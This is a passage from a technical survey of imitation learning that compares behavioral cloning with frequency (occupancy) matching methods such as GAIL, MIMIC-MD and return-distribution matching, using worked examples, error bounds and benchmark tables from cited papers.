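Adding the cloning objective with a small weight doesn't help either, although it is enough to break a tie. Suppose the learner adds $w$ times the average negative log-probability of the expert's actions per recording. In state 2 at the first step, this contributes $-0.1\,w\ln p$. For $p$ between 0.4 and 1, the matching objective rises with slope $0.1\,(H-3)$, and the new term falls with slope $0.1\,w/p$. The two balance at

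$$p=\frac{w}{H-3}.$$

The learner resets every time only if $w$ is at least $H-3$, which is 1 for a four-step task and 997 for a thousand-step task. If $w$ is below $0.4\,(H-3)$, the cloning term has no effect and $p$ stays at 0.4, so a weight that works in a short task can be useless in a long one.

Running both methods and keeping the better policy doesn't work in general either. Swamy and colleagues consider a problem in which a fair coin toss selects either this task or one that is hard for cloning. They show that both methods can then have losses of the same order as in their respective hard cases. Cloning's losses still come only from unvisited states.

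## What is lost when trajectories are reduced to frequencies

Matching reduces the expert's trajectories to a table of occupancies, which shows only how often each state-action pair came up at each time step. The table doesn't record what followed a particular action or how the expert responded. This loss matters a great deal for some experts, but it can't explain any of the wrong actions that sampling noise has caused in the examples so far. In the first two-state example, an episode lasts one step, so a trajectory is a single state-action pair and the table leaves nothing out. In the four-step task of Swamy and colleagues, cloning gets the right action from the same per-step frequencies that lead matching to the wrong one.

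### Why the counts are enough

If the expert's action depends only on the state and the time step, a trajectory $\tau=(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)$ has probability

$$\mathbb P^\pi(\tau)=\Big[\rho(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}P_h(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)\Big]\ \prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h).$$

The bracket contains only environment terms, and the last product only policy terms. Multiplying over all $N$ recordings and collecting equal factors gives

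$$\prod_{i=1}^N\mathbb P^\pi(\tau^i)=\big[\text{environment terms}\big]\ \prod_{h,s,a}\pi_h(a\mid s)^{N\hat d_h(s,a)}.$$

The exponent $N\hat d_h(s,a)$ is the number of recordings with the pair $(s,a)$ at step $h$. The recordings affect the relative likelihood of two policies only through these counts.

Suppose an expert is recorded twice on a two-step task. One recording visits state X twice, the other visits state Y twice, and the expert chooses "go" at every step. In a second pair of recordings, the expert again always chooses "go", but one recording visits X then Y and the other visits Y then X. Both pairs have the same state-action counts at each step. They suggest very different environments, but they support any given policy equally well.

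Statisticians call these counts a sufficient summary of the trajectories. Someone who had only the counts and the transition probabilities could draw a new set of trajectories at random from those with the same counts. Given the counts, the new set would have the same distribution as the original, whatever the expert's policy was. An algorithm that uses whole trajectories, including one that treats the early part of each trajectory separately, would therefore do equally well on average with the new set.

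The environment terms also cancel when we compare two policies on the same trajectory. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, use this cancellation to compare the probabilities of whole trajectories without knowing how the environment works.

Both methods have all the relevant information but use it differently. Behavioral cloning divides out how often the expert visited each state, while frequency matching includes it in the target.

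### The environment's luck as a target

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact formula for the difference. Their learner searches for a reward function $r$ and follows the policy $\pi_r$ that maximises this reward plus $\beta$ times the policy's entropy. The matching loss is the highest total that any policy can achieve under $r$, including the entropy bonus, minus the average reward that $r$ gives to the recordings. GAIL is based on the same kind of game. The cloning loss is the average negative log-probability of the recorded actions under $\pi_r$. The two are related by

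$$\hat L_{\text{match}}(r)=\beta\,\hat L_{\text{clone}}(\pi_r)-\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\hat{\mathbb E}\Big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-\mathbb E\big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,a_h\big]\Big].$$

Here $V_h(s)$ is the expected total reward from following $\pi_r$ from state $s$ onwards, and $\hat{\mathbb E}$ is the average over the recordings. Each bracket is the value of the state that came next minus the expected value of the next state, so it measures luck. For $h=0$, it compares the value of the starting state with the average value of starting states.

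With unlimited data, the luck averages out to zero and the two losses agree up to the factor $\beta$. Some luck remains when the data is finite, and because the luck term has a minus sign, the learner can reduce its loss by choosing a reward under which the recordings look lucky. Such a reward gives high value to states that came up too often and low value to states that came up too rarely.

In the first two-state example, with four recordings in X and six in Y, the luck term is $0.1\,[V(\text{Y})-V(\text{X})]$, so the learner gains by making X less valuable. Suppose rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The cloning loss alone would set the reward in X to 1 for going and −1 for stopping, and the learner would stop about twice in a billion visits. The matching loss lowers the value of X by reducing the reward for going, the only action the expert took there, to −0.86. The reward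 for stopping stays at −1. The two rewards are then almost equal, and the learner goes exactly 80% of the time.

If the starting state and every transition are deterministic, there is no luck, and the matching and cloning losses have the same minimisers. If they are random, removing the luck term makes the computation harder. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the matching loss is always convex in the reward, while the cloning loss generally is not. They leave open whether any algorithm of this kind can be both statistically optimal and computationally tractable under random transitions. The difficulty affects only learners that search over rewards, since a learner that can list the states in a table can simply divide each state-action count by the count for that state.

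### Rare states and common states

Cloning a deterministic expert can produce wrong actions only in states the expert did not visit in the demonstrations. The probability that the expert reaches such a state, called the missing mass, is on average at most $|\mathcal S|/N$ at each time step, while the error in the recorded frequencies can be of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/N}$.

These errors come mainly from different states. A state with probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)^N$ to the expected missing mass, which is largest when $p$ is about $1/N$ and negligible for common states. The error in the state's recorded frequency is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, which is largest for states that come up about half the time. With 100 recordings, a state with probability 0.5 is practically certain to appear, but its recorded frequency is off by 0.04 on average. The recordings therefore already show cloning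 which action to take in that state, while matching tries to reproduce a frequency that includes this error.

The next table shows how quickly the two quantities fall in a one-step task with 100 equally likely states.

| Recordings | Expected missing mass | Expected sum of absolute differences in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | about $2\times10^{-44}$ | 0.08 |

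Maximizing likelihood can also fail, because all policies that copy a deterministic expert's recorded actions are equally likely, including some that perform badly in unvisited states. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* concludes that maximum likelihood is not optimal for a learner that knows the transition probabilities, since such a learner can use state frequencies in those states.

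### An expert who tosses one coin

All of this assumes that the expert's action depends only on the state and the time step, but people's actions often depend on more than that. Take a task with one state, two steps and two actions, left and right. The expert tosses a coin at the start of each episode to choose an action, then takes that action at both steps. A learner tosses a new coin at each step.

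| Episode | Probability under the expert | Probability under the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Left, right | 0 | 0.25 |
| Right, left | 0 | 0.25 |
| Right, right | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The expert and the learner both go left half the time at each step, so the learner matches the expert's per-step occupancies exactly. But the expert always repeats the first action, and the learner repeats it only half the time. If the expert tossed a new coin at each step, the chance of seeing a repeated action in ten recordings in a row would be 1 in 1,024. The per-step counts are no longer sufficient here because they don't record whether an action was repeated.

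Whether this matters depends on the goal. If each move left earns 1, both agents earn 1 on average, but the expert's return is either 0 or 2, with a variance of 1, while the learner's return has a variance of 0.5. If the task succeeds only when the two actions agree, the expert always succeeds and the learner fails half the time. The difference grows with the length of the episode. Over ten steps, the learner keeps to one direction in one of every 512 episodes on average, and the variance of its return is 2.5, compared with 25 for the expert.

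The popular explanation is right about this expert, but it isn't a reason to prefer cloning to matching. A cloned policy that depends only on the state and the time step also learns to go left half the time at each step. Both methods fail because the state omits the previous action, and either can reproduce the expert if the state includes it.

Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023) describe a practical version of the problem in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*. A robot has to get around an obstacle that demonstrators sometimes pass on the left and sometimes on the right. Each demonstrator commits to one side, so the current action depends on earlier ones. A learner that chooses a side again at each step may switch back and forth and hit the obstacle.

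Block and colleagues' main measure of success compares the learner with the expert one time step at a time. For each step, runs of the two are paired so that they disagree as rarely as possible, and the measure is the probability of a noticeable disagreement at the worst step. A low value guarantees similar expected costs if the cost is bounded, varies smoothly and adds up over time steps. The coin-tossing learner would score perfectly on this measure. Block and colleagues need stronger conditions to imitate the joint distribution over actions, and they prove that such conditions are necessary.

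Their learner also predicts short sequences of actions, or chunks, instead of single actions. Each item in a chunk is a small controller that steers the robot back towards the demonstrated path. A learner that chose both actions at once would solve the two-step coin problem. In the ten-step version, choosing two actions at a time would keep to one direction in one episode out of 16, which is much better than one in 512 but still poor. A real robot should do better, because after a few steps its position usually shows which side it has chosen.

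### Matching the distribution of returns

Average reward also poorly summarizes the behavior of an expert who cares about risk. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) therefore trains the learner to match the whole distribution of the expert's return, the total reward in an episode. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average change in return needed to turn the learner's distribution into the expert's.

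In their three-step example, the agent is first sent, with equal probability, to a state that gives a reward of 1 or a state that gives 0. Both lead to the same final state, where one action gives 0 and the other gives 1. The expert takes the action that gives 1 only when the earlier reward was 0, so the total reward in every episode is 1.

A learner that sees only the final state and the time step can't compensate in this way. If it takes the rewarded action half the time, it matches the expert's per-step frequencies and also earns 1 on average. But it earns 0 in a quarter of its episodes and 2 in another quarter, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5. No other probability reduces this distance, because whatever the learner does in the final state, its return differs from the expert's by 1 in half of its episodes.

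A small Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ guarantees more than matching frequencies does. The average returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and the variances of the returns differ by at most $4H\varepsilon$. The average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, a common measure of risk, differs by at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, given the reward function, a policy can reproduce the expert's return distribution exactly using only the state, the time step and the reward so far, instead of the whole history. To limit the number of distinct reward totals, they round each reward to a multiple of $\theta$, which adds an error of at most $H\theta$. Their first algorithm, RS-BC, is behavioral cloning with the rounded reward so far added to the state. Their second, RS-KT, also needs the transition probabilities. It estimates the expert's return distribution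 from the recordings and finds the policy whose return distribution is closest to that estimate.

They tested both on 50 random tasks with two states, two actions and five steps. The baselines were ordinary behavior cloning and MIMIC-MD, which copies the expert's recorded actions where they exist and matches frequencies elsewhere. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance.

| Method | Expert uses history, 20 recordings | Expert uses history, 10,000 recordings | Expert uses state and step only, 20 recordings | Expert uses state and step only, 10,000 recordings |
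|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.099 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.127 | 0.068 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.005 | 0.102 | 0.004 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.011 | 0.118 | 0.010 |

When the expert uses history, cloning and MIMIC-MD stop improving at the same error, because neither can output a policy that depends on the past. Plain cloning is the best of the four methods when the expert doesn't use history, even though cloning is given neither the reward nor the transition probabilities.

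RS-KT needs on the order of $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ recordings, regardless of the number of states and actions. It matches the distribution of a single number, the return, and that distribution is far easier to estimate than a large table of frequencies. In tasks with 300 states and 10,000 recordings, cloning had an error of 0.174 and RS-BC had an error of 0.166, while the estimated return distribution was off by only 0.008. Lazzati and Metelli didn't run RS-KT itself on these tasks, but they argue that its error is at most twice that of the estimate.

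Lazzati and Metelli prove that reproducing everything about an arbitrary history-dependent expert can take exponentially many recordings, even if the learner knows the environment. Suppose the environment moves at random among ten states, so that after nine moves there are a billion equally likely histories. The expert's last action can depend on the history in any way, so each recording reveals the right action for only one history. The missing mass now consists of unseen histories instead of unseen states. After almost a billion recordings, about 37% of the histories are still missing, and with two actions the learner guesses wrong in half of them.

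The same is true of return distributions when they are compared by total variation. Lazzati and Metelli construct a reward that assigns a different power of ten to every combination of state, action and time step. The digits of the return then encode the whole trajectory, so matching the returns exactly would require matching the trajectories exactly. Most of these differences in return are tiny, so they add little to the Wasserstein distance. Under that distance, about $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$ recordings are enough to estimate the return distribution under every possible reward at once, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. Whether a learner can efficiently compute a policy that matches all those distributions is an open question.

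### Divergences between whole trajectories

A different approach is to compare the expert's and the learner's probabilities for entire trajectories. If both policies depend only on the state and the time step, the environment terms cancel in the KL divergence, which becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbb P^{\pi^E},\mathbb P^{\pi}\big)=\sum_{h=1}^H\sum_s d_h^E(s)\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_h^E(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

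Cloning minimises this sum, which is one part of the forward KL divergence between per-step frequencies, added up over all steps. The other part, the divergence between state frequencies, is never negative, so the total is at least the divergence between trajectories. For this kind of expert, a learner that closely matched the true frequencies at every step would therefore closely match the trajectories too. For the coin-tossing expert, the per-step divergences are all zero, but the divergence between trajectories is $\log 2\approx0.69$.

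Comparing whole trajectories limits the loss on goals that depend on the entire episode. Rohatgi and colleagues consider tasks in which the state contains the full history, as it does for a language model. If the total reward always lies between 0 and 1, the most a learner can lose under any such reward is exactly the total variation distance between the two trajectory distributions (half the sum of absolute differences). In the coin example, with the history included in the state, this distance is 0.5, and a reward of 1 for repeating the first action produces exactly that loss. For text, this bound applies to any such score of the finished answer, such as whether a proof is correct.

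Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning provides this kind of guarantee. Cloning maximises the likelihood of whole trajectories, so standard theory bounds the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of $(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2$ over all trajectories, where $p$ and $q$ are a trajectory's probabilities under the expert and the learner. If the learner chooses from a finite class $\Pi$ that contains the expert's policy, the squared distance is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a deterministic expert, the lost reward is at most $4R$ times the squared distance, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward.

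The proof avoids the usual argument about compounding errors by considering whether two policies ever disagree during an episode. One policy controls the episode, while the action the other would have taken is recorded at each step. The probability that they disagree at least once is the same whichever policy is in control, because both follow the same trajectory until they first disagree. Foster and colleagues can therefore measure disagreement on the expert's trajectories and apply the result to the learner's, without an extra factor for the horizon. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's loss relative to the maximum reward didn't grow with episode length.

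The size of the policy class can reintroduce the horizon into the bound. If the policy can differ at every step, $\log|\Pi|$ is $H|\mathcal S|\log|\mathcal A|$. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the bound is then again of order $H^2|\mathcal S|/N$, up to logarithmic factors.

For experts who randomise, Foster and colleagues find that the loss can be of order $1/\sqrt N$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives a bound of order $|\mathcal S|H^2\log(N)/N$ for such experts. The two results are compatible because the faster rate is for the loss averaged over sets of recordings, where cases in which the cloned policy happens to earn more than the expert offset those in which it earns less.

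Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a trajectory-level guarantee for matching with an entropy bonus when the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed number of features. The excess KL divergence between trajectories, relative to the best reward in the class, falls as $1/N$. The improvement over the $1/\sqrt N$ of earlier results is smaller than it appears, because a KL divergence of order $1/N$ still allows a total variation distance, and so a loss of reward, of order $1/\sqrt N$. Random transitions can also make the constant larger.

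All these guarantees are weaker when no available policy behaves like the expert, for example when the expert uses the history and the learner sees only the current state. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a cloned policy's squared Hellinger distance from the expert can then be about $H$ times that of the best policy in the class.

A method called the ρ-estimator avoids this factor by using information that the counts don't contain. To compare two policies, it multiplies their probability ratios along each trajectory and applies a function with values between −1 and 1 to the product. A single strange trajectory can therefore never count for more than 1, whereas in cloning it can contribute a large error at each of its $H$ steps. The counts are enough for cloning because a logarithm turns the product into a sum over steps. The bounded function doesn't produce such a sum, so the estimator also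 requires data on which actions occurred together.

Rohatgi and colleagues consider the estimator impractical because it requires solving a difficult min-max problem. They also prove that any method that minimises a sum of per-step losses must sometimes lose a factor of order $H$. But in the task they use for that proof, the best policy's squared distance from the expert is only $2^{-H}$, which is too small to matter in long episodes.

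*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) points out that the factor also depends on the choice of divergence. With unlimited data, cloning finds the policy in the class with the smallest KL divergence from the expert's trajectories. That policy can still be far from the best by Hellinger distance, because KL divergence heavily penalises a policy that gives almost no probability to something the expert does occasionally.

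## When later time steps force the correct action

On the simulated robots that researchers usually test, matching generally does much better than cloning. Xu and colleagues compared the two on Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward until it falls. Each learner had one recording of the expert. The table gives the average imitation gap over five runs. Where the gap is negative, the learner earned slightly more than the expert.

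| Time steps in an episode | Cloning | Total variation matching |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 15.9 |
| 500 | 571 | −5.5 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

Over 100 steps, behavioral cloning did at least as well as matching the expert's state-action frequencies. Over 1,000 steps, cloning lost most of the reward. With ten recordings of the expert instead of one, it still lost 1,397 in reward, while matching lost 7.

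### Tasks in which one mistake is final

Xu and colleagues explain this with a class of tasks that have good states and bad states. In a good state, the expert's action earns 1 and can lead to any good state. Every other action earns nothing and leads to a bad state. Bad states are absorbing, meaning the agent can never leave them, and it earns nothing there. The expert never enters a bad state, so the recordings don't include any. Examples of bad states are a robot having fallen and, in some Atari games, a player having missed the ball.

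The smallest example has two good states, X and Y, one bad state and two time steps. Episodes start in X or Y with equal probability. The expert always goes, which leads to X or Y with equal probability, while stopping leads to the bad state. Two recordings of the expert both start in X, and at the second step one is in X and the other is in Y. Neither recording shows what to do in Y at the first step.

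Let $p$ be the probability that the learner goes in Y at the first step, and suppose that it goes everywhere else. At the first step the total error is 1 whatever $p$ is. Going in X is 0.5 less frequent than in the recordings, and the 0.5 of probability in Y counts as error under either action. The second step does depend on $p$:

| At the second step | Recorded frequency | Learner's frequency |
|---|---|---|
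| X, go | 0.5 | $0.25(1+p)$ |
| Y, go | 0.5 | $0.25(1+p)$ |
| Bad state | 0 | $0.5(1-p)$ |

The errors in this table add up to $1-p$, so the whole objective is $2-p$, which is minimized only at $p=1$. Matching therefore recovers the expert's action in a state it has no data on, and its imitation gap is zero. Cloning has to guess in Y, so it stops in a quarter of all episodes and loses both rewards each time, for a gap of 0.5.

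If both recordings had been in X at the second step, the objective would be $2.5-0.5p$, and the learner would still go in Y at the first step. But Y would then have no data at the second step either, and no later step would determine which action to take there, so every action would be optimal. A learner that chose at random would lose 0.25, while cloning would lose about 0.69.

### Working backwards from the last step

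The general proof uses backward induction, starting at the end of the episode and moving towards the beginning.

1. At the last step, earlier actions have already fixed how often the learner is in each state. Taking the expert's action in every good state is optimal, though not always uniquely. The smallest error the learner can reach in a good state is the difference between its own frequency there and the recorded one.
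2. One step earlier, take a good state where the learner sometimes chooses a wrong action, and move a small probability $\eta$ from that action to the expert's. The error at this step cannot rise. At the next step, the bad states lose $\eta$ and the good states gain it. Let $q$ be the share of $\eta$ that lands in good states where the learner's frequency is below the recorded one. The error then changes by
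$$-\eta-\eta q+\eta(1-q)=-2\eta q.$$
3. The share $q$ is greater than zero. The recorded frequencies of the good states add up to one, but a learner that makes mistakes spends some of its time in bad states. At least one good state must therefore fall short of its recorded frequency, and the expert's action can lead to every good state, including that one. Only the expert's action is optimal.
4. The same calculation now applies to the step before, and so on back to the first. Every later step adds its own reduction in error.

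The argument covers both visited and unvisited states and holds however inaccurate the recorded frequencies are, but it requires the good states to lead to one another. Suppose instead that going keeps the agent where it is, that stopping still leads to the bad state, and that four of ten recordings start in X and six in Y. A learner that stops in X one time in five at the first step is later in X with frequency 0.4, in Y with frequency 0.5 and in the bad state with frequency 0.1. Its error is 0.2 at every step, the same as for a learner that always goes. The two therefore tie again, and each stop now loses the reward for the rest of the episode. The Jensen–Shannon divergence would break the tie because it penalises unrecorded states more than an excess in recorded ones.

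The last step stays exposed because nothing comes after it. The learner arrives there with the expert's own state frequencies, which leaves an ordinary one-step matching problem, ties included. It can lose at most one step's reward, so the expected imitation gap is at most of order

$$\min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{N}}\right\}.$$

The horizon $H$ does not appear. The general bound for total variation matching is $H$ times larger when recordings are plentiful.

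In practice, training does not reach the exact minimum of the learner's objective. If it gets within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, Xu and colleagues add a term of order $\varepsilon/c$ to the bound, where $c$ is the smallest probability of getting from one good state to another at any later step. The guarantee is therefore weak in tasks where some good states are very hard to reach.

### How cloning's mistakes compound

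Cloning's objective treats each time step separately, so the consequences of an action never enter it. Suppose that a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and earns nothing afterwards. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs the remaining $H-t+1$ rewards. The expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\ \le\ \min\{H,\ \varepsilon H^2\}.$$

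With one mistake per thousand steps, this comes to 0.055 over 10 steps, 4.9 over 100 and 368 over 1,000.

For cloning, $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $|\mathcal S|/N$, the missing mass at each step, which gives a rate of $|\mathcal S|H^2/N$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no method without access to the environment has a better worst-case rate, apart from constants. Even a learner that can practise for $N$ episodes and query the expert during them cannot improve on this rate.

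The task used in that proof has a bad absorbing state. One good state is common, and each of the others occurs with probability $1/(N+1)$ at every step, so $N$ recordings miss any given one about 37% of the time. The agent eventually meets a state missing from the recordings, and a single wrong guess there ends its rewards. Xu and colleagues point out that this task belongs to their class, so matching loses at most about one step's reward in the worst known case for cloning.

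For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove a bound that grows only linearly with $H$ if the policy uses the same parameters at every time step, as most neural networks do. In the Hopper test, cloning's average loss per step still rose from 0.03 over 100 steps to 3.1 over 2,000. This doesn't contradict the bound, which shrinks as the number of recordings grows and so guarantees very little when there is only one.

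These rates assume that the learner can copy an action exactly. A robot's motor commands are continuous, so a cloned policy's actions are slightly wrong even in recorded states. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system damps disturbances by itself. In the paper's simulated example, sending no commands eventually worked better than any learned policy.

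The result covers every method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a similarly simple policy, including frequency matching without access to the environment. More complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid the problem in the example. A method that uses knowledge of how the environment responds can also avoid it, but may require a very large amount of computation.

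### Twenty states and a thousand steps

To check that neural networks did not cause the Hopper results, Xu and colleagues ran both methods on the 20-state task that showed how loose the general bound can be, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The task has 19 good states, one bad state and two actions, and episodes start in each good state equally often. The last three rows below are derived from the definitions, not measured. They assume that the expert's action leads to every good state with equal probability, and they assume the worst tie-breaking for matching.

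| Recordings | Cloning's gap | Matching's gap | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998.87 | 0.71 | Measured |
| 4 | 998.57 | 0.64 | Measured |
| 10 | 997.60 | 0.55 | Measured |
| 100 | 602 | 0.17 | Calculated |
| 200 | 5.0 | 0.12 | Calculated |
| 300 | 0.02 | 0.10 | Calculated |

One recording shows the right action in one of the 19 good states at each step. With cloning, the learner guesses in the other 18, so it picks the wrong action 47% of the time and survives for about one step. This gives a loss of 998.89, almost exactly the measured figure. An exact matching learner makes no mistakes before the last step, where it can lose up to 0.95, depending on how it breaks ties in the 18 states without data.

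Matching does this despite the estimation error of about 1,895. The error is large because a single recording puts all its weight on one state at each step, while the expert's visits spread over 19. The learner cannot reproduce the recorded frequencies, but it only has to stay out of the bad state, and even one recording is enough to make that the best policy. When Xu and colleagues varied the horizon from 100 to 2,000 steps, matching's gap stayed between 0.69 and 0.71, while cloning lost nearly all the reward each time. Other matching methods did about as well as total variation matching.

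With enough data, cloning overtakes frequency matching, because cloning's errors in unvisited states disappear while matching's ties at the last step remain. The two bounds suggest that cloning should win only beyond about $|\mathcal S|H^4$ recordings, or 20 trillion here, but in the calculated rows the crossover comes just below 300. The gap arises because the bounds have to allow for very rare states, while every good state in this task is fairly common. Xu and colleagues are still right that cloning's advantage is tiny in such tasks. At 300 recordings, it is less than a tenth of one step's reward.

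### What decides between help and harm

Matching helps when wrong actions lead to states absent from the data, but it can do harm when they lead to recorded states that the sample happens to over-represent. The total variation discriminator gives any visit to an unrecorded state $+1$, the worst score, because the learner then visits that state more often than the data does. An action that leads only to such states therefore gets the worst score at every later step, and the expert's action cannot do worse.

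An over-represented state gets $-1$, the best score, so the learner in Swamy and colleagues' task preferred staying in state 2 to resetting.

Many real mistakes could have either result. Suppose that staying in that task leads to a permanent, never-recorded state with probability $f$, and to state 2 otherwise. If state 2 is over-represented, staying scores $f-(1-f)=2f-1$ on average at each later step, while resetting scores 0. Staying can cost up to 2 points at the first step, so it is certain to pay only if

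$$(1-2f)(H-1)>2.$$

This requires $f$ to be below one sixth in a four-step episode, and below a limit just under one half in a very long one. A mistake that leads to a fall more than half the time is never beneficial, however noisy the recordings are.

The same asymmetry holds for every f-divergence, since pairs missing from the recordings carry the steepest penalty the function allows. But the learner has to find out where its actions lead. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li et al.) proves that if the learner matches by the sum of absolute differences, with one recording and no access to the environment, the cloned policy is the only solution. Such a learner never sees the bad states, so it doesn't learn to avoid them.

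### Evidence from benchmarks

Xu and colleagues expect the failure on isolated absorbing states to be rare in practice, and results on the standard benchmarks do favour matching. In their 2025 paper on model-based adversarial imitation, Li and colleagues trained learners on 64 expert recordings of three simulated robots. The table gives each learner's average return over three runs as a percentage of the expert's. OPT-AIL is a recent adversarial method. MB-AIL, Li and colleagues' own method, also learns a model of the environment.

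| Robot | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79 | 89 | 95 | 96 |
| Walker2d | 58 | 81 | 91 | 90 |
| Humanoid | 6 | 27 | 34 | 99 |

All three robots can fall, and later steps help matching most when falling is possible. *Rethinking ValueDice* notes that tasks of this kind are also almost deterministic and start from nearly the same position every time, so the recordings contain little of the sampling noise that causes both failures. The theory therefore predicts good results on these robots, and those results do not show how often matching fails when the environment is random.

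The usual test procedure also puts cloning at a disadvantage. For example, *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* records ten demonstrations and keeps every twentieth step. This leaves 50 state-action pairs from a 1,000-step episode, so cloning can't train on the expert's actions in the other 950 states. The omission has little effect on matching, because the remaining pairs still show roughly how often each kind of state occurs.

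*Rethinking ValueDice* found that cloning nearly matched the expert on the standard locomotion tasks when given one complete recording and a penalty on large network weights to prevent overfitting. The paper explains that when transitions are deterministic, a cloned policy that starts where a recording started follows it to the end. Its errors therefore do not compound, and its bound falls to $|\mathcal S|H/N$.

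The same four researchers reported the Hopper gap of 2,543 for cloning with one recording. The two results are hard to reconcile unless training details matter a great deal, which they may well do. Without the weight penalty, cloning did well early in training and then got worse, so part of the Hopper gap could come from overfitting rather than from compounding errors in unvisited states.

An opponent adds variation that the learner cannot control. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) introduces a benchmark based on Klask, a tabletop game in which two players use magnetic pegs to try to get a ball into each other's goal. Training on 5 million recorded steps instead of 80,000 made cloning much better at predicting the expert's actions but no better at the game, where it stayed about 0.015 goals per episode below the expert.

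GAIL was slightly better than cloning at scoring. When the two played each other, GAIL scored about 1.36 goals for each goal cloning scored, though this comes from one trained policy per method. GAIL was also clumsier in self-play, where 20% of its episodes ended with a peg in its own goal, compared with 16% for cloning.

Sohm and colleagues warn against reading this as a limit of GAIL. Their GAIL learner could move five times as fast as the expert and ran at full speed on 99.65% of steps, so the discriminator may have told the two apart by speed alone. The comparison also doesn't show whether any of GAIL's mistakes came from matching noise.

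*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that controlled comparisons of cloning and adversarial imitation are still scarce. The theory predicts that cloning has the advantage when the expert is deterministic, transitions are random, mistakes are recoverable and the recordings are complete. None of these benchmarks meets all four conditions, so the claim that matching rarely fails in practice rests mostly on tasks where it was unlikely to fail.

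## Algorithms that keep the expert's recorded actions

Cloning keeps the expert's recorded actions, and matching lets a learner plan in states without recordings. A learner can get both advantages by copying the expert in recorded states and using frequencies only for the rest. Two algorithms, MIMIC-MD and replay estimation, do this with proven guarantees. Besides the recordings, both require the learner to know or be able to simulate how the environment responds to the expert's actions.

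### MIMIC-MD

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* designed MIMIC-MD for a deterministic expert and known transition probabilities. It has five steps.

1. Split the recordings at random into two halves, $\mathcal D_1$ and $\mathcal D_2$.
2. Call a state known at a time step if it occurs at that step in $\mathcal D_1$. Consider only policies that take the expert's action in every known state.
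3. For episodes that have passed only through known states so far, compute from the transition probabilities how often the expert is in each state at each step.
4. For episodes that have met at least one unknown state, count the frequencies in $\mathcal D_2$.
5. Among the policies allowed by step 2, choose the one that best matches the counts from step 4.

Let $U_h$ be the event that an episode has met an unknown state by step $h$, and let $\hat u_h(s,a)$ be the fraction of recordings in $\mathcal D_2$ that have done so and are at the pair $(s,a)$ at step $h$. The last step solves

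$$\min_{\pi\ \text{copies}\ \mathcal D_1}\ \sum_{h,s,a}\Big|\mathbb P^\pi\big(U_h,\ s_h=s,\ a_h=a\big)-\hat u_h(s,a)\Big|.$$

This objective omits the frequencies from step 3 because every allowed policy acts exactly like the expert until it meets an unknown state, so its frequencies up to that point already equal the expert's. Once an episode meets an unknown state, it counts towards the remainder from then on, even if it returns to known states, because its route back depended on an action that $\mathcal D_1$ does not contain.

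Without the split, the same recordings would determine which states are known and be used to measure the remainder. No recording would then leave the known states, so the measured remainder would always be zero. But the split also leaves the algorithm free to ignore an action that appears only in $\mathcal D_2$. The 2020 paper suggests that the split may be unnecessary, but its proof uses it.

The paper first wrote the problem in terms of polynomials of degree $H$, which are hard to minimise in general. Rajaraman and colleagues later showed that it is a convex program solvable in polynomial time. Subtracting the fixed frequencies of step 3 from a policy's total occupancy leaves the policy's remainder, so the objective is a sum of absolute values of linear functions of the occupancy, which is convex. Copying the expert adds one more linear condition, that wrong actions in known states have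 zero occupancy. An approximate solution is good enough, since stopping within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum adds at most about $\varepsilon$ to the loss.

### Why a smaller remainder gives a faster rate

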